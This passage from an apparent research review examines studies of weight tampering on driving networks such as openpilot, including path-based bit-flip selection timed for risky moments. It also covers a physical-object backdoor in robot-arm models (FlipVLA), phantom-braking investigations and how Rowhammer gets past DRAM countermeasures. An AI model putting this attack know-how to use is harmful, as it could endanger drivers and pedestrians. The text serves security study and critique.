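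Flip counts should be read with similar caution. Bai and colleagues needed almost ten times as many flips for VGG as for ResNet-18 with the same method and images, so a count from one classifier is a weak guide even to another classifier. A small loss of average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one class. An extra 0.16% of misread signs might be spread evenly or concentrated on one kind of sign, and a detector that loses 0.16% of its objects could be losing a large part of a rare class, such as wheelchair users. Testing a directly edited driving detector on video, with misses and phantoms counted separately for each class, would answer these questions much better than more tests on classifiers.

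## Simulated driving with altered weights

In a closed-loop simulation, the network's output steers a simulated car, and the car's new position determines which image the network receives next. An error can then grow as the car drifts, or disappear if the network steers the car back towards the middle of the lane. A test on recorded images can't show whether a wrong output would cause a crash, because the next image is the same whatever the network does.

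Two teams have used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test openpilot with altered weights. The software steers ordinary cars and controls their speed while the driver supervises. In its 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.10*, comma reported 20,000 users.

### Wrong distances and paths instead of missing boxes

openpilot's main network, Supercombo, doesn't produce a list of boxes. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues describe fifteen outputs. They include a planned path, lane lines, road edges, and the position of the lead vehicle (the one ahead) with a probability that it exists. Other software turns these estimates into steering and speed commands.

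A hidden hazard tends to appear as a wrong value in the network's output. Suppose the car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), 30 metres or 1.9 seconds behind another vehicle. If altered weights double the estimated distance to 60 metres, the planner calculates a gap of 3.8 seconds, which doesn't call for braking. The lead vehicle is still in the output, so a check for missing objects would not detect the error. On cars with radar, openpilot combines the network's estimate with the radar's, which may correct the distance but can't correct a planned path that bends into the next lane.

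These outputs also have no confidence threshold to absorb small errors. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) notes that the final layers output continuous quantities such as distance and speed, so an error in an earlier layer passes directly into these values. Most such errors are too small to matter on the road. The useful measure is how far the car strays before the network, a safety check or the driver corrects it.

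### One altered weight per drive

Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight, saved the altered network to a file and loaded it before the drive began. They chose double flips because common error-correcting memory can detect but not correct them. They were studying accidental faults, but an attacker who edited the model file could make the same change.

By their count, Supercombo has about 5.8 million weights. Each offers 496 different pairs of bits, which makes about 2.9 billion possible double flips, far too many to test. To find the important weights, they ranked them by

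importance = (*g* × *w*)²,

where *w* is the weight and *g* is its gradient. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so the network's error changes by about −*gw*. Squaring removes the sign, which gives a high rank to any weight whose removal would change the error a lot in either direction. They calculated the gradients on recordings of real drives. The highest-ranked weights were mostly in the early layers.

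Every drive used the same curved road in cloudy weather, with the same starting positions. Schmedding and colleagues counted a hazard when the self-driving car followed the lead vehicle too closely while travelling faster than it, or left the lane at speed by more than a set margin, for example 0.1 metres. They counted a collision with the lead vehicle, another car or a roadside object as an accident.

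| Altered weight | Drives that crossed a lane line | Drives with a hazard | Drives with an accident | Drives in which openpilot returned control to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| From the top 500 | 29.6% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| From the top 50 | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

The table combines the two kinds of accident, neither of which exceeded 0.3% on its own. The figures are percentages of drives, not of weights. An accident rate of 0.5% can't come from 50 single drives, so the team must have simulated several drives for each of the top 50 weights. A few very harmful weights could account for much of the 22.7%.

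Schmedding and colleagues attribute the low accident rate to openpilot's practice of returning control to the driver when its checks detect a problem. The most common alert appears when the planner can't find a workable combination of steering and speed. It appeared in 19.8% of drives with random weights, 10.9% with the top 500 and 4.0% with the top 50. Across the same three conditions, the warning that steering had reached its limit rose from 1.9% to 3.0% and then 3.9%. Communication errors never appeared in more than 0.5% of drives.

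The weights that caused the most hazards set off the fewest planner alerts. A likely reason is that random flips either did nothing or produced paths so wild that the planner rejected them, while changes to influential weights more often produced wrong but drivable paths. For the top 50, the three alerts add up to about 8% of drives, yet openpilot returned control in 18.3%. The paper doesn't explain this gap, so it is unclear how much warning drivers would have had.

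The low accident rate has other possible explanations. A car can stray 0.1 metres out of its lane without hitting anything. With the top-ranked weights, hazards began only after 15 seconds and were still increasing steeply near 50 seconds, so longer drives might have produced more accidents.

### An agent with no safety checks

Schmedding and colleagues ran the same experiment on Learning by Cheating, a research agent that drives without human supervision. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli had already used this agent in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) to study how a lasting fault affects a series of images. The agent takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It predicts five points on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers the car along them. The agent has no alerts or safety checks.

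Every hazard led to an accident. The accident rate was 5.9% when the altered weights were chosen at random, 12% when they came from the top 500 and 14% when they came from the top 50. The unaltered agent had no accidents. The hazards usually appeared within one or two seconds. In one case, an altered weight in the layer for left turns displaced only one of the five points. The car followed a curve fitted through all five, took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

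The top exponent bit may explain many of these failures. A random pair of bits in a 32-bit number includes it 6.25% of the time, close to the 5.9% accident rate for random weights. In a separate test on the top 500 weights, flipping a single exponent bit caused more hazards than flipping two or three bits. The 14% rate for the top 50 is too high for that bit alone to explain, so other bits must also matter in the most influential weights.

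Openpilot's alerts and driver may not explain the whole difference in accidents, because the two systems also have different networks and only the openpilot drives included a lead vehicle. Running openpilot with its alerts switched off would test this better. Clipping extreme values inside the agent's network eliminated its accidents for some altered weights, so at least some of them were preventable without a driver.

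### Choosing bits by their effect on the path

The 2026 study, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, adds a search for the bits that do the most damage. The team starts with 100 weights ranked by the same formula and searches in rounds, as Rakin and colleagues did in 2019, keeping the flip in each round that moves the predicted path furthest on recorded driving, until they have two flips. They look for the greatest forward shift to cause unwanted acceleration, or the greatest shift to one side to cause a swerve. Most of the selected bits were exponent and sign bits, so the team limited the search to the upper 16 bits of each weight.

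The team's software also monitors the drive and switches to the altered network at a risky moment. To cause acceleration, it waits until the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap is below a limit such as 2.5 seconds, or 39 metres at 35 mph. To cause a swerve, it waits until the car is moving fast enough and is already close to the lane edge on the side it will swerve toward. An attacker who only replaces a model file couldn't time the attack this way, because that requires a program on the car that monitors the drive and changes the weights.

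Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested openpilot 0.8.9 in four situations, each starting at 35 mph with a 50-metre gap to the vehicle ahead. The car followed a curve, slowed for an intersection, met a full stop, or had another vehicle cut in. They tested five kinds of error (acceleration, a swerve to either side, and acceleration combined with each swerve) 20 times each in every situation, for a total of 400 drives of up to 60 seconds each.

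| Selected bits | When the change took effect | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2024 ranking, top 50 weights | Random moment | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 17.7 s |
| 2024 ranking, top 20 weights | Random moment | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Path-based search | Random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% | 6.5 s |
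| Path-based search | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% | 3.6 s |

Each drive ended at its first collision, so the two collision rates can be added. With the path-based search, 80.5% of drives ended in a collision when the timing was random and 85.5% when it was chosen. If each figure comes from 400 drives, a five-point difference is near the limit of what chance could produce. Choosing the timing had a clearer effect on the average time to a hazard, which it cut by nearly half.

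The paper reports that better timing increased hazards and accidents for every selection method, but its figures for the top 20 weights contradict this. With better timing, the share of drives that followed too closely fell from 3% to 1.5%, as did the share that hit the vehicle ahead. These are too few events to show that better timing made driving safer.

Swerves were more dangerous than acceleration. When the team chose bits to steer the car right, the car left its lane in every drive, after 1.3 seconds on average, and 87.5% of drives ended in a collision, after 2.9 seconds on average. Bits chosen only for acceleration caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in 43.75% of drives, after 5.3 seconds on average. This makes sense because a lane edge is always close, while unwanted acceleration is dangerous only if something is in front of the car.

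The collision rates are a better guide to the danger than the paper's headline figure of 29.56 times as many "hazard-inducing critical faults" as the best alternative. That figure matches the sum of the two hazard rates for the path-based search (118.25%) divided by the same sum for the top 20 weights (4%). Drives with both hazards count twice, and even with unaltered weights the car left the lane in 1% of drives, a quarter of the 4%.

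Even those rates may overstate what would happen on a road. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often openpilot alerted the driver or how often a driver could have taken over, although they warn that altered weights can delay or suppress hazard warnings. The simulated car may also have lacked a safeguard. In a real car, openpilot connects through a device called panda, which enforces limits on openpilot's commands. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), which used the same openpilot and CARLA versions, explains that the simulation bypasses panda, so that study kept its false commands within panda's limits. If Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up without such limits, their simulated car could have turned or accelerated more sharply than a real one.

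Neither openpilot study covers needless braking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues searched for acceleration and swerves, and Schmedding and colleagues counted only close following, lane departures and collisions. An altered weight that made the lead vehicle seem much closer than it was could have stopped the car in traffic without appearing in either set of results.

### Why the 2024 ranking failed in the 2026 test

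The two studies found different hazard rates for the top 50 weights. In the 2024 study, altering one of them caused a hazard in 22.7% of drives. When the 2026 team re-ran the selection method, the hazard rates were the same as with unaltered weights. The accident results differ much less, as accidents were rare with this method in both studies. The studies share an author, Xugui Zhou, so the second team is unlikely to have misunderstood the first.

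Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradient-based ranking "fails to capture safety-critical fault sensitivity". But their search starts from the top 100 weights in a gradient-based ranking and causes collisions in most drives, so those 100 weights must include some very dangerous ones, and the ranking can't be the only problem.

The choice of bits is the most likely reason for the disagreement. The 2026 team flipped only sign bits when it re-ran the older method. Each weight has one sign bit, so a double flip must have changed the signs of two separate weights. In the 2024 study, both flips were in the same weight and could include exponent bits. If the pairs were random, 44% of them contained at least one exponent bit. An exponent flip can change a weight far more than a sign flip can. The path-based search could also use exponent bits, so the 2026 comparison gave the new method a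 major advantage unrelated to measuring the path.

Timing may have contributed. In 2024, the altered weight was in place from the start. Hazards with the top 50 appeared only after 15 seconds and became more frequent towards the end. In the 2026 test with random timing, the change took effect between 20 and 40 seconds into a 60-second drive, so a slow drift would sometimes have had too little time to become a hazard.

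The road may have affected lane departures. The 2024 drives all followed a curve on which even the unaltered car crossed a lane line 10% of the time, so a slight extra error could have pushed it past the hazard margin. Only one of the four situations in 2026 was designed around a curve. The road is a weaker explanation for close following. A sudden stop or a vehicle cutting in should make that hazard more likely, yet altering the top 50 weights never caused it in 2026.

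The software version is harder to judge because Schmedding and colleagues don't state which openpilot release they used. A different release could contain a retrained network, with different weight values and a different top 50. The teams may also have measured the network's error differently when they calculated the gradients, which would change the ranking even for identical weights.

Running openpilot 0.8.9 twice could settle most of this, once flipping only sign bits in the top 50 weights and once flipping random pairs from all 32 bits in the same weights. Until then, the 2026 result is good evidence that sign flips in those weights do little to this network, but weak evidence against the 2024 ranking.

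### A newer version of openpilot

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. They searched only for acceleration and tested only two scenarios, the curve and the slowdown at an intersection, with 20 drives each. The car followed too closely in 35% of drives, left the lane in 50% and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. When they used the top 50 weights from the older ranking, the car left the lane in 2.5% of drives and never crashed.

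The collision rate of 27.5% (11 of 40 drives) is lower than the 43.75% for acceleration in version 0.8.9, but this doesn't show that the newer network is more robust. The new test is small, and the earlier figure includes the full-stop and cut-in scenarios, where hitting the vehicle ahead is easier. The collisions do show that using numbers with fewer bits and a new design didn't remove the vulnerability.

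The surrounding software has also changed. According to *openpilot 0.10*, that release removed the optimiser that had calculated a feasible steering path from the network's prediction. The most common alert in the 2024 study appeared when this type of optimiser failed, so those alert rates may no longer apply to steering. In the default driving mode, speed control still relied on detecting the lead vehicle, so a wrong estimate of its distance could still cause a rear-end collision.

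Training for rough conditions is unlikely to protect a network against weight tampering, for the same reason that adversarial training doesn't. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes adding many kinds of simulated physical noise during training, which prepares the network for disturbances to the car's movement but not for changes to its weights.

Neither team tested version 0.11, in which a small network outputs driving actions directly. *openpilot 0.11* describes training that network to recover from noise in its actions and observations. An error in the lead-vehicle estimate should matter less in this version, except when the fallback is active. However, an altered weight in the action network could affect steering without first changing any visible estimate of the road.

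### Networks that control robot arms

The closest evidence on networks that output actions comes from robotics. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026) tested networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. In one set of simulated tasks, flipping three chosen bits in a network with 8-bit weights reduced its success rate from 88% to zero in 50 attempts. After 300 random flips, it still succeeded 80% of the time. Across four sets of tasks, one to five chosen flips were enough.

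Some of the networks, which start with random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps, were much harder to disrupt. Stopping them from completing their tasks took about 100 to 300 chosen flips. This result may have limited relevance to openpilot 0.11, which uses a similar process to simulate driving during training but drives with a separate, smaller network.

The paper suggests that modest errors accumulate over roughly 200 steps until the task fails. Its longest tasks failed after a single flip, which supports this. But three flips in the 8-bit network changed each movement by 0.105 on average, compared with a typical movement of 0.169. That is already a large error at every step, so accumulation may only partly explain the failures.

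The team also tested a real robot arm that had to place a block in a bowl. They simulated bit flips by writing 100 altered values into the weights. The arm succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 with the original weights and 16 of 20 after 100 random changes. Of the chosen changes, 99 were in the layer that outputs the movements, while the random ones could fall anywhere in the network. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing that layer from the effect of choosing particular bits within it.

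The August study failed to create a backdoor because its changes also ruined performance when the trigger was absent. In November, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created one with 68 flips and a trigger that looks like a physical object, such as a red mug in the simulated scene. Sixty flips make one internal feature respond strongly to the mug and negatively to everything else. A function similar to ReLU then reduces the negative values almost to zero. The other eight flips enlarge a single weight that carries the remaining signal towards the robot's movements.

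Across two networks and four sets of tasks, the success rate with the trigger visible fell from 75–97% to below 10%. With no objects added to the scene, it fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. With other objects in place of the trigger, the average fall was at most 6 points in any set of tasks. Orange mugs also caused some failures, with success rates between 65% and 83%.

The two robot studies also show that the damage from random bit flips depends heavily on the number format. The 300 random flips in 8-bit weights had little effect, but in *FlipVLA*, 68 random flips in bfloat16 weights reduced success to zero with or without the trigger. If every bit is equally likely to be flipped, 68 flips in bfloat16 have about a 99% chance of hitting the top exponent bit of at least one weight.

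These results are relevant to cars because driving involves the same basic loop, in which a camera image leads to an action, the action changes the next image, and the altered weights affect every step. The results make it more plausible that a few chosen changes to the weights could disable a driving network, or that an object rather than an artificial pattern could trigger a backdoor.

The flip counts and failure rates for robot arms don't carry over to driving. The robot networks have billions of weights, while Supercombo has millions. A robot arm fails its task if it drops a block, which is rarely dangerous, and a car can make small steering errors for hours without crashing. *FlipVLA* also disrupts the arm's task without controlling what the arm does instead, so it doesn't show that an attacker could make a car ignore one cyclist and otherwise drive normally.

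Distance would also make the attack harder on a road. The attack in *FlipVLA* still worked fairly well with a mug half the original size, but the mug was always near the arm. A roadside trigger would first appear only a few pixels wide, and the backdoor would have to respond early enough to affect the car before it passed the trigger.

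## What missed and phantom objects do to braking and swerving

The simulated drives with altered weights often ended in collisions, but none tested needless braking or a car that works from a list of detected objects. For such a car, simple mechanics gives a first estimate of the harm a missed or phantom object can do.

### A pedestrian detected half a second late

A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

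*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Take a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s². It covers 4.2 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking, or about 18 metres in total.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. If the detector reports the pedestrian immediately, the car stops just in time. If the detector misses the pedestrian for half a second, the car travels another 6.9 metres before braking and hits them at about 35 km/h.

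When the pedestrian appears exactly at the stopping distance, an extra delay *L* gives an impact speed of √(2*avL*), as long as the brakes act before the impact. Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest in the first moments of delay. A delay of a tenth of a second leads to an impact at 16 km/h, and with a delay of a full second the car hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

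With more room, the same error may do no harm. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the car has 1.6 seconds to spare, so a half-second miss still leaves time to stop. A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than that margin. Altered weights can cause errors that persist across many frames, so extra distance protects less against them than against a brief glitch.

### Needless braking and the car behind

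A phantom obstacle can endanger the people behind the car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 metres) apart, and the front car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, but still hits the front car.

The front car stops after 13.8 metres, which gives the second car 27.7 metres of road. The second car needs 34.6 metres: 20.8 before its driver reacts and 13.8 to brake. It is 6.9 metres short and hits the stopped car at about 35 km/h. The impact speed matches the pedestrian example because the brakes come on half a second too late in both cases.

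If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the car behind avoids a collision at any speed only when the gap in seconds is at least as long as its driver's reaction time.

A briefer phantom may cause only a near miss. The second driver repeats the front car's slowdown 1.5 seconds later, so the gap shrinks by the speed the front car lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If the phantom disappears after one second of braking, the front car has slowed by 7 metres per second. If it then holds its new speed, the gap shrinks by 10.5 metres, leaving 3.4 metres between the cars.

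### Errors that lead to a swerve

If a car can't stop in time, its planner may steer around the obstacle instead. A sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² moves a car 2 metres to the side in one second. In that second, the car travels 14 metres at 50 km/h, about the same as its braking distance, and 28 metres at 100 km/h, when braking to a stop takes 55 metres. Swerving therefore has a greater advantage over braking at high speed, although this calculation ignores the time needed to straighten up again. A planner may swerve around a phantom that appears close ahead for the same reason.

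A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side, so moving 2 metres sideways takes it more than a metre into the next lane. If another vehicle is there and the object list includes it, the planner should reject that path and brake. The car could still swerve into the vehicle to avoid the phantom if the planner rates hitting the phantom as the worse outcome, or if the vehicle is approaching quickly from behind and is still out of sensor range.

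A missed vehicle is more directly dangerous than a phantom, because the object list then shows an occupied lane as free, and the planner might choose that lane for an emergency swerve or an ordinary lane change. The two errors are worst together, when a phantom prompts the car to leave its lane and a miss hides the vehicle in the next one. In the worked example of a detector score, reversing the sign of one weight caused both kinds of error.

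Causing a particular swerve would be harder than causing needless braking, because the false and missing objects must be in the right places at the same time. Crude damage to the weights would probably not achieve this. If phantoms cover most of the image, as they did in the tests of YOLOv3, the planner has no free path to swerve into and will probably brake.

### Errors injected at a simulated crossing

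The worked examples assume a fixed delay and a fixed response. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) instead let a simulated planner respond to errors as it drove. They inserted the errors directly into the planner's input data, so the experiment involved no neural network or altered weights.

In each run, the car had to cross a one-way street used by five vehicles that had the right of way. The planner predicted the gaps between them and adjusted the throttle and brakes so the car would arrive in the middle of a gap. The team ran 18,356 valid simulations, 8,695 of them without injected errors. All runs included ordinary sensor noise.

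| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region, 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 times |
| Vehicle positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Delayed data | 1.81 times |
| Wrong distances to all vehicles | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. The collision rate without injected errors works out to about 1.3%, so the odds in the table correspond to collisions in about 6% of runs in the missed-vehicle group and 3% in the phantom group.

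Delaying the data by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but delaying it by 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one, which fits the stopping-distance example.

These averages understate the danger of a lasting error. Errors meant to last a whole run were either injected at the start or not at all. The probability of injection was set to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so only about 18% of these runs contained an error. Even so, the odds of a collision across all these runs were 3.86 times those of the runs without injected errors. If the unaffected runs crashed at the usual 1.3% rate, about a fifth of the runs with an error must have ended in a collision. That estimate combines all six kinds of error, but it is more relevant to weight tampering than the averages in the table.

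Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle by 1.60 metres, from 8.62 metres, but the errors can't explain the whole reduction. In the group with lasting errors, the average reduction was 1.73 metres. If it came only from the 18% of runs that contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62. The runs with and without error injection probably differed in some other way.

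The collision results look more reliable. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from normal when the error probability was 1% or 5%, but rose to 8.53 times normal at 50%.

The experiment doesn't show that misses are generally more dangerous than phantoms, because no car followed the simulated one, so needless braking couldn't cause a rear-end collision. When Nascimento and colleagues hid or invented the first or second crossing vehicle, the odds of a collision rose five- or sixfold, but when they did this with the third, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. They tested only one intersection, and their simple planner controlled speed but not steering, so the results provide no evidence about swerving.

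### How few false frames can cause an accident

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), Jha, Cui and colleagues tested false perception on a more complete system. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator with two cameras and a lidar. Without changing any weights, their program altered the pixels of one camera's images so that Apollo lost track of a nearby object or misjudged its path.

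The program also chose when to attack. To hide a pedestrian crossing the road, it altered a median of 14 consecutive frames, or just under a second of video. This caused an accident in 82.6% of 144 runs. Hiding a vehicle ahead took a median of 48 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and caused an accident in 31.7% of 101 runs. Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run that ended in an accident, so the false perception delayed braking rather than preventing it.

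Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between pedestrians and vehicles to the lidar, which detected vehicles from farther away. When the camera lost a distant vehicle, the lidar could still detect it, but for a pedestrian at the same distance, Apollo had only the camera.

They also made harmless objects seem to enter the car's path. With a parked car, this took a median of 48 frames and caused emergency braking in 94.6% of 148 runs. With a pedestrian standing beside the lane, it took 24 frames and caused emergency braking in 78.5% of 135 runs. Both objects were real and only their perceived positions were false, so they were not strictly phantoms, but they caused the same needless braking.

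Some of the accidents that Jha and colleagues counted might have been near misses on a real road. The simulator stopped when the car came within four metres of an object, so they counted an accident whenever the car's safety margin fell below four metres. They defined this margin as the clear distance ahead minus the distance needed for a comfortable stop.

Timing made a large difference. When the program hid the pedestrian at a random moment and for a random duration, accidents fell from 82.6% to 10.4% of runs. In another 131 drives, the program also chose the object and the kind of error at random, and caused no accidents.

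An attacker who alters the model file doesn't need such timing if the network then misses pedestrians whenever they appear, because the error will also occur at the most dangerous moment. A miss of 14 frames wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because Apollo's unaltered detector sometimes missed simulated pedestrians for longer. About 1% of its misses, counting badly placed boxes as well as complete misses, lasted at least 31 frames.

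### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. She was then about 100 metres away, and a car at that speed can stop in 35 metres with the delay and braking from the worked example.

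The system kept tracking her but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, explains that each new classification reset her tracking history, so the system did not register that she was moving into the car's path. A count of missed objects would not have included this error, because she was in the system's output the whole time.

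The wrong prediction also affected the plan to swerve. According to *Blind Spot*, the system planned a path around her, treating her as stationary, 1.5 seconds before impact. When the lidar data showed a moving bicycle on a collision course, the system abandoned the plan. A false speed or direction can therefore make an evasive path unusable even when the object's current position is correct.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the crash, and it was designed not to apply emergency braking merely to reduce the impact. It relied on the human operator, who had been watching television on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Under the same assumptions as before, hard braking from the moment of detection would have lowered the impact speed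 to about 22 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

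### Why suppressing false alarms can delay a real response

Uber appears to have limited its emergency manoeuvres partly because of false alarms. *Blind Spot* reports that the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. Uber also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's driving system was active. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection because Uber had not fully replaced those functions.

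A less drastic way to suppress false alarms is to wait for more frames before reacting. In a system that updates ten times a second, each extra frame delays the reaction by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If the car in the pedestrian example waited for three extra frames, it would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h instead of stopping in time.

Requiring two sensors to agree can have a similar effect. In the Apollo tests, disagreement between the camera and the lidar delayed the system's response to pedestrians even though the camera had already detected them.

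If the car waits extra frames to confirm an object before braking, it will still brake for a phantom that altered weights produce for several seconds, and it will respond more slowly to every real pedestrian. Frequent phantoms might also lead engineers to weaken emergency braking, or drivers to override it out of habit. An attack that causes only phantoms could therefore make the car less likely to stop for a real hazard.

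### Phantom braking on US roads

Cars sometimes brake for no visible reason even when no one has tampered with them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has investigated several such cases.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 (695,000 cars) | 25,900 | None identified | Closed in June 2026 without action by Tesla |
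| Zoox automated driving systems (258) | 4 | 4 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 (2.99 million cars) | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 that may be related | Upgraded in April 2024, with a software update from Honda in July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–22 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis, outcome unknown |

The Tesla complaints concerned cruise control and driver assistance, not automatic emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars traveling at highway speeds typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

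The distance between cars helps explain why NHTSA identified no rear-end collisions. If a car loses 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A one-second gap at 65 mph is 29 metres, so 16 metres would remain. NHTSA closed the case because of the low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had far fewer vehicles but more serious results. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists, three of which caused injuries. The system had overreacted to real people, so these were not clear cases of phantom objects. NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* that in the first two incidents the vehicle had braked in response to another road user. NHTSA's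 recall notice (2025) gives two possible triggers for the braking: a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk.

The largest investigation concerns automatic emergency braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* puts the number of cars at 2.99 million. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it had identified 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to the alleged defect. Honda argued that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. In its *Product Update* (2026), however, American Honda acknowledged "software programming issues" that could cause unexpected braking, and offered new software for some of the older cars. It is unclear whether NHTSA has finished its investigation.

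NHTSA has also examined complaints that the Honda Insight and Passport braked with no apparent obstruction ahead. Three of those complaints alleged crashes, with eight injuries.

If the Tesla cars had crashed at the same rate per vehicle as the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA would have found about 11 crashes instead of none. Emergency braking usually slows a car more sharply than cruise control does, which could explain part of the difference. But the Honda crashes are allegations, and many of the Hondas had been on the road longer, so the comparison is rough.

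### How far these cases apply to tampering

The records suggest that these failures resulted from design decisions, software errors and, in Tempe, a distracted operator. Investigators did not trace any of them to altered weights, so these cases don't show how likely tampering is or how easily an attacker could cause the same errors on purpose.

These incidents are better evidence about what happens after perception goes wrong. A planner that receives a false object or a wrong class responds the same way whether the cause is a shadow, poor training or a changed weight. The Tesla and Honda complaints suggest that false alarms can make production cars brake despite trackers and other checks. In the Tempe crash, the system detected a person for more than five seconds and still failed to slow down for her.

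Failures caused by tampering may occur more often and last longer than natural ones. Many of the Tesla complaints involved particular light conditions, and the braking was usually brief. Tampering could cause errors in a much wider range of conditions, or errors that last long enough for the car to stop completely. The absence of collisions in the Tesla case is therefore weak evidence that a deliberate attack would cause none.

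The Tesla case also suggests roughly how soon a regulator might notice fleet-wide phantom braking. Complaints began to rise in November 2021, and NHTSA opened its investigation in February 2022, after receiving 314. Tampering that caused similar braking could go unnoticed for months among ordinary complaints.

Misses could take even longer to show up in complaints. A driver may not notice that the system failed to detect a pedestrian on the pavement, because the car would have driven past anyway.

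## What has been shown on real hardware and real vehicles

Most of the experiments described so far altered a software copy of a network. Researchers have also broken into the computers of production cars and, separately, changed weights in the memory of desktop computers and graphics cards. No published attack has altered a perception network inside a production car and shown that the car then drives differently.

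The closest physical test of how altered weights affect a machine is the robot arm experiment, in which the arm failed all 20 attempts. That experiment only simulated the bit flips, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* does not claim that an attacker could produce 100 to 300 chosen flips in real memory.

### How Rowhammer works

A computer keeps the weights it is using in DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes it regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the graphics memory that Lin, Qu and colleagues studied in *GPUThor* (2026). The storage cells sit in rows, and the memory has to open a whole row to read anything in it. As Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ρHammer*, each opening draws a little charge from the rows next to it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes,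 a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses the data it changes, so ordinary access permissions don't stop it.

Memory makers responded by adding a countermeasure to their chips, starting with DDR4, the desktop memory standard before the current DDR5. These chips check for rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Each chip can track only a limited number of rows, so newer attacks get past the countermeasure by opening many decoy rows as well.

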